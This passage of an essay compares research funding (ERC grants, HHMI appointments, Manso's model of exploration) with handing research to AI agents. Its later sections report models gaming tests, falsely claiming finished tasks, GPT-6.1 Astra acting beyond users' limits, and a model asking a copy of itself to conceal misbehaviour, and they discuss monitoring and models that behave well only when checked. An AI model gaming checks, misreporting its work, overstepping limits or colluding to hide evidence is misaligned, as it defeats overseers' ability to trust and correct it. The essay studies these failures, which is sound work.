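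The low response rate weakens the survey, but less than it might seem. Respondents' universities received only about 5 percent less research money than those of all the professors Myers and Tham contacted. Myers and Tham also varied the rewards and reminders at random, and the response rate rose from 1.9 percent with neither to about 4.5 percent with both. They used this variation to check whether professors who were harder to persuade had different preferences, and found little sign that they did. But this check compares people who responded readily with people who needed a nudge, so it doesn't directly test the preferences of the more than 95 percent who never completed the survey.

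The survey's most serious gap is that its imaginary grants varied only in money and time. In Manso's model, a long commitment encourages exploration because a researcher who fails early can still earn a reward later. The imaginary grant ended on a fixed date, with no review and no prospect of renewal, so it was closer to the fixed wage in the lemonade-stand experiment than to the scheme that worked best. It also came on top of whatever else the professor had, so it offered much less security than an HHMI appointment. The survey is therefore good evidence that adding years to an ordinary grant does little, but only weak evidence about what happens when a funder tolerates early failure and rewards later success.

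Funders can also give a scientist a long horizon without promising all the money at the start. In *Designing Scientific Grants*, Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) favor staged grants, which pay out in steps, as a way to get scientists to use the money productively. They also say that the interaction between different stages of funding needs more study. Staging fits Manso's theory only if a poor result at the first step doesn't automatically end the funding. Otherwise it becomes a series of short contracts, which in his model can leave nobody willing to try the new method.

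### The European Research Council's winners and losers

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund "high-risk/high-gain" research. Winners receive up to five years of funding for a topic they choose. From 2007 to 2013, the period Veugelers and colleagues studied, scientists two to twelve years past their PhD could win up to €1.5 million or €2 million, and established scientists up to €2.5 million. About one application in ten succeeded.

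Panels of scientists chose the winners in two stages. In the first, they read a short proposal and a CV, and passed just over a fifth of the applications. In the second, they read the full proposal and outside experts' reports, and funded about half of the remaining applications. Younger applicants also had an interview. The ERC told panel members to look for ground-breaking work, but left them free to choose as they liked.

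Veugelers and colleagues had no access to the proposals, so they judged each applicant's appetite for risk by their published papers. As in the Japanese study, they looked at which journals a paper cites together, but they counted only pairs that no earlier paper had cited together. A pair scored higher if the two journals were usually cited alongside very different journals. They called an applicant's record risky if it included at least one paper from the previous five years that ranked in the most novel 1 percent of its field, as 14 percent of records did. Earlier work had found that such papers are more likely than others to be very highly cited, but also to be among the least cited.

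Raw success rates showed no strong penalty for novelty, but a penalty appeared when Veugelers and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers, the field, the country and other factors. Their estimates imply that an applicant with a 10 percent chance of funding would have had about a 7 percent chance with a highly novel paper on their record, and about a 20 percent chance with a paper among the most cited 1 percent. Applicants with both kinds of paper did better than those with neither, but worse than those with only the highly cited kind.

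The panels may have objected to something other than novelty. Scientists with unusual records may write proposals that are harder to carry out, and a scientist with one novel paper may have proposed something safe. But reviewers do seem to mark down novelty when they see it. Veugelers and colleagues cite an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which more novel proposals received worse scores. They also report that the penalty was larger for early-career applicants, because panels gave young scientists less benefit of the doubt. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

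Veugelers and colleagues compared the five years before each application with the five years after, for both winners and unsuccessful applicants, to find out whether the grants changed what the winners did. Established scientists who won were no more likely to publish highly novel papers than they would have been without the grant. Early-career winners were more likely to do so, but only when compared with applicants who had reached the second stage and lost.

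Part of that difference came from the losers, who published less novel work than before. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the share of winners with a highly novel paper rose from 14 to 15 percent, while the share of losers with one fell from 14 to 11 percent. The method would put the grant's effect at 4 percentage points, although 3 of them come from the losers' decline. If the winners' novel work would also have declined without funding, the grant protected them. But if the losers became cautious because they were turned down, the grant changed little, and the competition did some harm.

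Veugelers and colleagues cautiously favor the second explanation. They suggest that young scientists who came close to winning learned that taking risks hurt their chances, and prepared safer applications for the next round. This would also explain why the effect disappears in the broader comparison, since people who failed at the first stage were further from success and had less reason to adjust. But the second-stage losers were also the most similar to the winners, so comparing those two groups is the fairest test.

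Veugelers and colleagues may overstate the losers' decline because they removed 340 unsuccessful applications from scientists who won an ERC grant within the next five years. They had good reason to, since ERC money would have paid for some of those scientists' later work, but this also removed some of the most successful people from the group of losers. As with the Pioneer Awards, five years may also be too short a time to judge.

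The ERC provided the data, and Reinhilde Veugelers sat on its governing council from 2013 to 2018, but the findings are not flattering to the ERC. The journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), uses "novel" instead of "risky" in its title, which more accurately describes what the study measured. It repeats the result for early-career winners and adds that the penalty for novelty was greater for applicants outside the top host institutions.

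### Why the two studies point to different career stages

In the American survey, longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks. In Europe, having a grant was associated with more novel work only among younger scientists. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Myers and Tham compared long grants with short ones, and everyone in their survey had a grant. Veugelers and colleagues compared people who had a grant with people who didn't. Since ERC grants ran for about the same length of time, their study can't show whether longer ones would have helped.

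For a young scientist, winning a grant may matter more than how long the money lasts. An ERC grant pays for a first research team and shows universities that a panel of leading scientists picked this person out of ten applicants, which Veugelers and colleagues note can help the winner get a permanent post or promotion. A hypothetical grant awarded without a competition carries no such prestige, so it can't do much about the tenure decision that Myers and Tham think makes young professors cautious. An ERC grant adds less for an established scientist, who already has a permanent post and other funding, though a few extra years may still make a risky project slightly more practical.

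The groups also differ more than their labels suggest. The ERC's early-career winners averaged 35 or 40 years old depending on the scheme, and some may already have had permanent jobs. The Americans without tenure included many people who would never be considered for it, and they seem to account for much of the negative result. The outcomes differ too, since a project that a professor considers riskier need not involve citing an unusual combination of journals. The survey option closest to the ERC measure is probably the one about projects less related to current work, and Myers and Tham found no clear effect of grant length on that option at any career stage.

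If job security connects the two results, a funder that wants young scientists to take risks would do better to help them keep their posts than to add years to their grants. It could, for example, persuade universities to delay tenure decisions until the grants end. The ERC findings also suggest looking at what happens to applicants who narrowly lose. A longer grant affects only the applicants who win it, and some of the caution that Veugelers and colleagues found was among those who didn't. Reviewers and agencies may also have their own reasons to avoid risk, as Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers argue in *Funding Risky Research* (2021).

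## What happens when AI systems are given set tasks and open questions

The schemes described so far all give money to people. Laboratories can now also give work to an AI researcher, meaning an AI system that plans and runs research tasks with limited human help. Like funders, they can either set a target and a way to measure it, or pose a question and let the system work out what would answer it.

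In 2026, two teams tested Claude Opus 4.8, a system made by the AI company Anthropic. One team gave it ten problems, each with a target and a score, and it made progress on all of them. The other team gave it two open research questions, and experts rejected both of the papers it wrote.

### Ten problems with a score attached

The ten problems were alignment failures, ways an AI model behaves badly despite its developers' wishes. They included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated researchers retrain small, freely available models to misbehave less, without making them worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

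This brief was narrower than most project grants. Four agents first surveyed the literature, and then five AI researchers worked in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an AI researcher chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the retrained model and posted the result on a leaderboard all five could read. The AI researchers could use any method except copying a stronger model's answers, generating data with a larger model or training on the test questions. A monitor, also built on Claude, checked their code against these rules before each run.

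Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests of a behavior. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}$$

Here $s_b^0$ is the original model's score and $s_b$ is the retrained model's. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which penalizes uneven results. Closing 50, 50 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks gives about 29 percent, while the ordinary average would be 37 percent. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified, whatever its score.

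For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the AI researchers never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Most of the gains also appeared in audits, in which another AI system acts out conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. The AI researchers are therefore unlikely to have simply learned to pass the tests. A few did try to cheat, and Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent), mostly because an AI researcher had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

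The winning methods were fairly conventional. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, an approach the AI researchers had found in the literature. For power seeking, 95 percent used a single family of training techniques. The variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly as the scores rose. In Manso's terms this was mostly exploitation, and it worked. Chen and colleagues also ran two AI researchers that could submit only methods an AI judge rated as novel. Both matched or beat the ordinary runs on the scored benchmarks, but in the audits one did much better and the other did worse.

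Another test came closer to real AI development. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, against 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The two versions may differ more in respects the audit didn't cover.

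### Why the human comparison isn't a contest

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues carried out each idea and scored it in the same way as the AI researchers' methods. For all seven failures, the best AI method beat the best human idea, and the AI researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

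For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check on general abilities, so the AI researchers had little to beat. For the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted a plan they couldn't revise, while the AI researchers learned from roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes a method look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of two points, the top one would appear about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

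The comparison mainly shows that repeated attempts have become cheap. An AI researcher costs about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Running five AI researchers for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the cost of graphics processors, which is less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 runs in which the AI researchers chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that AI researchers may not need guidance from experienced people. But this result applies only to guidance on methods, because people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks and decided what counted as damage to the model. Those decisions are a large part of what a principal investigator does.

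### OpenAI's research intern

Companies describe their own use of AI researchers in similar terms. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern." OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

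Within those limits, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in the research organization by mid-August. They mostly write code, give technical help and monitor experiments, and very little of their output is high-level planning.

Over the previous six months, the agents also needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they needed more steering as tasks got harder. These tasks are much shorter than the longest ones in OpenAI's definition, so the intern probably isn't doing several days of work alone very often. But OpenAI counts a task with one small correction the same as one that a person had to rescue, so the figure doesn't show how much help the agents needed.

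The success rates are also hard to generalize from. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Its staff also chose what to delegate, and presumably gave agents tasks they expected the agents to manage. This is a selection effect like the one in the HHMI study, but it involves tasks rather than people. Agents might do much worse on a random sample of research problems.

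Independent evidence supports the view that agents have become good at tightly defined research work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems given the code and data could reproduce the results of published papers about 20 percent of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, they were close to the maximum score on the benchmark that measures this. The task leaves an agent very little to decide, because the study is already finished and the agent only has to produce the same numbers.

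### Two open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied how AI agents do research without a score to aim for. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an AI agent the main question from a paper that its authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The original authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

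They did this with two papers. One is about how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other is about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and access to the web.

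The personas paper got a 2 (reject) on the conference's six-point scale, and the other paper got a 1 (strong reject). Before the results were in, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance of a weak accept or better, and their median guess was 30 percent.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in three times, to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

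The agents' main fault was how they handled evidence. They began with reasonable hypotheses, close to the researchers' own, but dropped them after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, treating failure in these tests like failure in a large experiment. Manso's explorer also goes back to the known method after a failure, but that makes sense only if the failure is informative. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an idea has a 50 percent chance of being right. A large experiment would confirm a right idea 90 percent of the time and a small one 30 percent, and neither ever confirms a wrong idea. If the large experiment fails, the chance that the idea is right falls to 9 percent. If the small one fails, the chance falls only to 41 percent, and the idea still deserves a proper test.

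The agents then overstated what the failures meant. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the second paper, wrote that the agent made "a huge leap" in concluding, after trying a few signals from inside the model without success, that no such signal could work. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute found the experiments in the personas paper "bizarre, and hard to understand," but gave it 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark. Both agents also produced minor findings that interested the authors, including that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely.

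Neither agent was short of time or money. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five, even though its instructions set a minimum time for exploring. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. Each also got an extra day. One used it to run a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed. The other stopped with two hours left, although its own AI reviewer still rated its paper a weak reject. The extra day changed little, and Myers and Tham's survey suggested the same about adding years to a scientist's grant.

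An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper did not recommend acceptance in any round, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same data and methods. These changes made the papers more honest but harder to read. Both ran over the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to hide or misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments contradicted.

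The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions themselves, so they may have been harsher than other reviewers would have been. Kirgis and colleagues accept this but still consider the papers unambiguously poor. They repeated the test on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, and found nearly all the same failures.

Some developers have had more success with blind review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. One of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, and a paper by Intology's system Zochi was accepted at a major language-processing conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the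 acceptances. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's account of its own research seems to point the other way. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure comes from a new index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

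The index uses a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, a person writes a broad prompt and supervises while the AI does most of the task. At AL5, it would identify the problem, decide what work to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's measured work is at AL3 or above, and none is at AL5.

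Claude can lead a task without choosing it, because a person still writes the prompt, which could ask for anything from a routine software change to an answer to an open question. The index measures how much of the work Claude led, but it doesn't distinguish between these kinds of task or assess the quality of the work. The agents in the shadow evaluations would probably qualify as leading, because they completed nearly every step from a short brief, but both of their papers failed.

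Anthropic also built the index itself, from internal records that included Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The index could also exaggerate the growth. If many tasks were already near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all to AL4 within a few months. Even so, a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is probably too large for labeling alone to explain.

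An outside check has only partly helped. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

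### Closer to project grants than to appointments

All four cases look more like project grants than like person-based funding, though they differ in how much they left to the AI.

| Case | Who chose the problem | What the AI could decide | How people or systems judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The research team | Training method and data | Automatic scores |
| OpenAI's intern | OpenAI's staff | How to do a well-defined task | An AI classifier, for the published success rates |
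| Kirgis and colleagues | The authors of the original papers | Hypotheses, experiments and conclusions | Review by those authors |
| Anthropic's "leads" level | Whoever wrote the prompt | Most of the steps | Human supervision; Claude models rated AI's role |

Even the shadow evaluations resemble a project grant that has a title but no aims. An HHMI investigator can drop a question and take up a better one, but these agents had to answer the question they were given. None of the four cases involves an AI that picks its own problems, so they can't show whether one would use that freedom well. Whether an AI could earn that freedom through its conduct is a separate question.

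Results were best where people had specified the most, but this doesn't prove that specification caused the better results. The same model did well for Chen and colleagues and badly for Kirgis and colleagues, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. But the two studies used different agent software and different standards. Chen and colleagues asked whether a method beat an untrained model, while Kirgis and colleagues asked whether a paper deserved a place at a top conference. Many of the AI researchers' methods for sycophancy would probably have fallen short of the conference standard too, because they built on an approach already in the literature.

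The comparisons with people are also uneven, the first in the AI's favor and the second against it. In the first study, the human researchers had eight hours and one attempt, while the AI had up to 48 hours and about 150 attempts. In the second, the AI had six days to match work that had taken the authors months. Nobody gave a skilled person new to the question the same six days and budget, so it's unclear how much of the failure was due to the AI and how much to the deadline.

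Two questions are also too few to estimate a success rate. Agents that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail on both one time in four. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation because the failures had so much in common. But Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that demand creativity, and agents might do better on more incremental ones. The researchers also don't know how much progress in AI depends on open questions rather than steady improvement on existing measures. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

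There is some evidence that AI systems' research judgment is improving. A secondhand summary of Anthropic's June essay, on gentic.news, reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points. It also reports that when choosing the next step in a research session, the best model beat the human's choice 64 percent of the time in April, compared with 51 percent the previous November. Anthropic is reporting on its own models, and choosing the next step in a session that a person has started is easier than deciding when to abandon a whole approach. Still, these figures make it risky to treat the two rejected papers as evidence of a lasting limit.

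Better agents could also make open research harder to judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that many alignment research tasks are vaguely defined and hard to supervise, so automated work could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The reviewers easily spotted the flaws in the two rejected papers, partly because they had already spent months answering the same questions. A laboratory that delegates an unanswered question won't have reviewers with that experience.

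## Whether an AI researcher can be backed like a trusted person

A funder that backs a scientist for seven years can't check most of the work while it is going on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) relies instead on its investigators' record of independent work, their judgment about when to give up on an idea, and the fact that they could lose their careers if they waste the money. After several years, a panel that knows the field also reviews their work.

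In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate research. Someone judging the accuracy of a string theory textbook can check its claims or look at the process behind it, such as the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most evaluation mixes the two, and the process matters more when the evaluator can't judge the product. Person-based funding depends heavily on judging the process, because the funder pays for work that doesn't exist yet. Carlsmith points out that researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but that such evidence is harder to get about an AI.

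### A record that lasts 75 days

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its leading model at the time, is dated 3 September. The company launched the model's successor 75 days later, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). At that pace, OpenAI would release about 34 models during a seven-year HHMI term.

A new version may also behave worse than the old one. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behavior in internal tests than its predecessor. A good record for GPT-6 Astra would therefore have been a poor guide to the next version's behavior.

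Nobody can rerun a scientist's career, but a laboratory can give a new model every question it gave the old one. Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, suggest using finished research that is too recent to be in a model's training data, so that people already know the answers. A laboratory could build a track record this way in days. It would show less than HHMI's jury wants to see, because people, rather than the model, would have chosen all the questions.

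Developers also test their models' conduct directly. About 50 pages of OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra cover topics such as whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users and how well people can monitor it. A funder rarely has such systematic evidence about a scientist's conduct.

### Cheating and the meaning of a good score

Most of the evidence on AI systems comes from tasks that a program can score, and some models cheat on them. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests or used prohibited methods, and the result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

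| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates range from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks, and METR considers none of them robust. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it believes the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect the cheating rate.

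Other models have similar faults. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished its task in 29 percent of samples. These faults matter in open-ended research because a question may have no answer within reach, and a funder that tolerates failure needs the researcher to report it.

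METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had noticed and reported the misconduct, and so would probably notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of models don't hide what they do, and evaluators catch half of these cheating at least once. The other 10 percent hide their cheating so well that evaluators never catch it. About 18 percent of models with a clean record would then be hiding cheating, compared with 10 percent of all models. To interpret a clean record, a laboratory needs other evidence, such as access to a model's reasoning. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't provide enough of such evidence.

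OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### No career to protect

The comparison between instructing an AI and hiring a person draws heavily on *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). An ideal contract would set out what a worker receives for every action in every situation, but nobody can write one because people can't foresee every situation, describing them all would cost too much, and courts can't verify everything that happens. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome for an AI, is incomplete for much the same reasons.

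In their main example, a contract pays someone for each box they carry across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the person will walk around one that appears in the way. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. The person understands that the contract has unwritten terms and has reasons to follow them. The employer could fire them or charge them for the damage, their reputation could suffer, and they might feel guilty.

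Research grants have gaps like this too. An R01 doesn't list every shortcut a scientist mustn't take, and an HHMI appointment hardly specifies the work. Both funders rely on professional norms to fill the gaps, and scientists who ignore those norms can lose their jobs.

Manso's funder has to promise patience to get people to explore, but an AI researcher has no job to lose and doesn't need that promise. Manso's funder also rewards late success, and it is hard to see what would replace that reward when a developer retires a model within months. The papers of HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years.

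In principle, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, an AI doesn't need incentives because its designers choose its goal. In practice, it pursues the goal they specified, which may differ from the one they intended. This limits how far the economic case for funding people applies to AI. When a contract can't cover everything, economists usually advise giving control to the person whose decisions outside the contract matter most to the result. In research, that is often the scientist. At the extreme, this means selling the business to the agent, who then cares about everything that affects its value. The equivalent for an AI would be to give it the full set of human goals, which nobody knows how to do.

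A person or company can have a stake in the AI's work instead. OpenAI, for example, gave up a planned launch because of GPT-6.1 Astra's conduct, although a company that sells a model has aims besides good science. A funder could also back a human scientist who delegates work to AI researchers and is responsible for the results. That would be ordinary person-based funding, with the AI as part of the laboratory.

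### Cheap attempts and shared mistakes

HHMI's patience is expensive because it keeps paying scientists who fail a review. A failed attempt by an AI researcher can cost only a few hundred dollars in model use, and the laboratory can start again the same day. The laboratory can therefore run many attempts at once instead of waiting for one researcher to recover from a failure.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each attempt at a hard question has a 5 percent chance of producing a sound answer. If 20 attempts are independent, the chance of at least one sound answer is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. But copies of one model share the same training, so if one copy abandons the right idea after a weak test, the others may well do the same. In the extreme case, where all the copies succeed or fail together, the chance for 20 attempts is still 5 percent.

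Someone also has to recognize the sound answer. If one attempt in 20 is sound, and a reviewer accepts 90 percent of sound answers and 10 percent of unsound ones, 20 attempts will produce on average 0.9 accepted answers that are sound and 1.9 that aren't. Only about a third of the accepted answers are sound, and running more attempts doesn't change that share. Repeated attempts therefore help most when answers are easy to check.

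Using copies of the same model as reviewers is risky because they may miss the same errors and may not be neutral. According to METR, the incidents that OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

### Changing direction and overstepping limits

Backing a person makes sense partly because scientists learn things their funders don't know and change their plans accordingly. The agents in the shadow evaluations changed plans badly, dropping reasonable ideas after weak tests. Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research among the tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed. If they are right, people will struggle to train an AI to do it well, or to tell whether it does.

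OpenAI had a related difficulty with GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at keeping to users' limits. It could carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still let it push through obstacles.

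People admire Capecchi for pushing through obstacles, and he went against his funder's advice. But he spent NIH's money on experiments in his own laboratory and reported the results when he applied for renewal, so reviewers could judge what he had done. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on both staying within its authorized scope and telling users accurately what it had done. Reviewers need an accurate account to judge whether a bold decision was a good one.

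The comparison also suggests separating the choice of question from permission to act. An HHMI investigator can switch to a different disease without asking, but still needs approval for experiments on animals. Similarly, a laboratory could let an AI researcher choose its own hypotheses while tightly limiting which systems it can reach. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Neither Bloomberg nor IBTimes UK gives figures on whether GPT-6.2 Astra keeps to its scope better than the version OpenAI shelved.

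Willingness to ask for help might be evidence of good judgment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reason that human correction sets back a misaligned AI more than an aligned one, since it changes more of what the AI would have done. An AI that seeks correction may therefore be better aligned. Checking which decisions the AI brings to people would be a better test than counting its requests, because an AI could ask for help only where it already agreed with them.

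### Whether a late review could tell good work from bad

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Most natural science is less clear-cut, but experiments and mathematics eventually settle many disagreements. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often fail to agree. Some alignment research is conceptual, including work on threats that don't exist yet and on overall strategy. A late review like HHMI's would work fairly well for experimental alignment research, but much less well for conceptual work.

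Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic about review. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Scientists can usually recover from such errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not have that much time, because a company could release a dangerous system based on a mistaken safety assessment.

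Shared errors also weaken a large body of evidence. Ten papers might each conclude that a new model is safe, each with a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20 percent. Human scientists share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share training data and methods.

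HHMI's panels kept their task manageable by reading only five papers, which the investigator chose. Bowkis and colleagues consider a similar shortcut, in which an AI picks the few papers that matter most. They object that reviewers would then have to trust the AI's judgment about which papers matter.

### The arguments for trusting and for specifying

The case for trusting an AI researcher is that alignment questions are too ill-defined to write into a brief. Carlsmith expects that building safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will require ideas and strategies that people must judge without being able to test them. A brief for such work would have to name something measurable, and Holmström described how people then neglect whatever is hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect the same of AI and conclude that it can be better not to reward an easily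 measured result at all.

Close supervision also has a drawback. In an economic model that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, an agent who expects the boss to overrule them has less reason to learn about the problem. The boss may get better work by staying uninformed, which makes a promise not to interfere believable. HHMI's light supervision works in a similar way.

People may have little choice about whether to trust AI researchers. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that avoiding deference to AI systems becomes less practical as they improve, and that controlling them eventually becomes infeasible. On this view, laboratories should prepare to trust AI systems well, because they will end up trusting them anyway. Redwood Research thinks the safest approach would be to hand over to systems only slightly above the minimum level of capability.

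But these arguments are stronger against specification than in favor of trusting AI. A laboratory could give ill-defined questions to people and well-defined ones to AI. Carlsmith's main objection to relying on people alone is that they are slow and scarce, so the case for trusting AI with open questions depends heavily on how little time there is.

People who would specify and check AI's work until it earns trust can argue that its failures could do more harm. When an HHMI investigator publishes a flop, HHMI loses some money, but a flawed safety assessment could cause serious harm before anyone has a chance to try again. They can also argue that starting with checkable work would help people learn to judge work that is harder to check. Carlsmith wants laboratories to begin with experimental research, where review is strongest, and use it to find better ways to judge other research. For example,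 physicists who don't know string theory could use AI systems to try to reproduce recent results in the field, which would show how well people can supervise work they don't fully understand.

This position is weakest where it moves from work that people can check to work that they can't. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on easy physics problems, testing it on harder ones that people can still mark, and using the result to predict how it will do on problems too hard for people to mark. Funders make a similar inference when they back a scientist on the strength of past papers, but they have long experience of how people behave. An AI that worked carefully only when it expected to be checked would pass all of these tests.

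For now, the case for specifying and checking an AI's work is stronger than the case for giving it an open mandate. GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably keep to limits that people had set, and an open mandate leaves many more limits unstated. METR's results show that even a record on well-defined tasks can be hard to interpret. Both findings concern particular models from 2026 and don't show that AI systems will always be untrustworthy.

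### The same question as a brief and as a mandate

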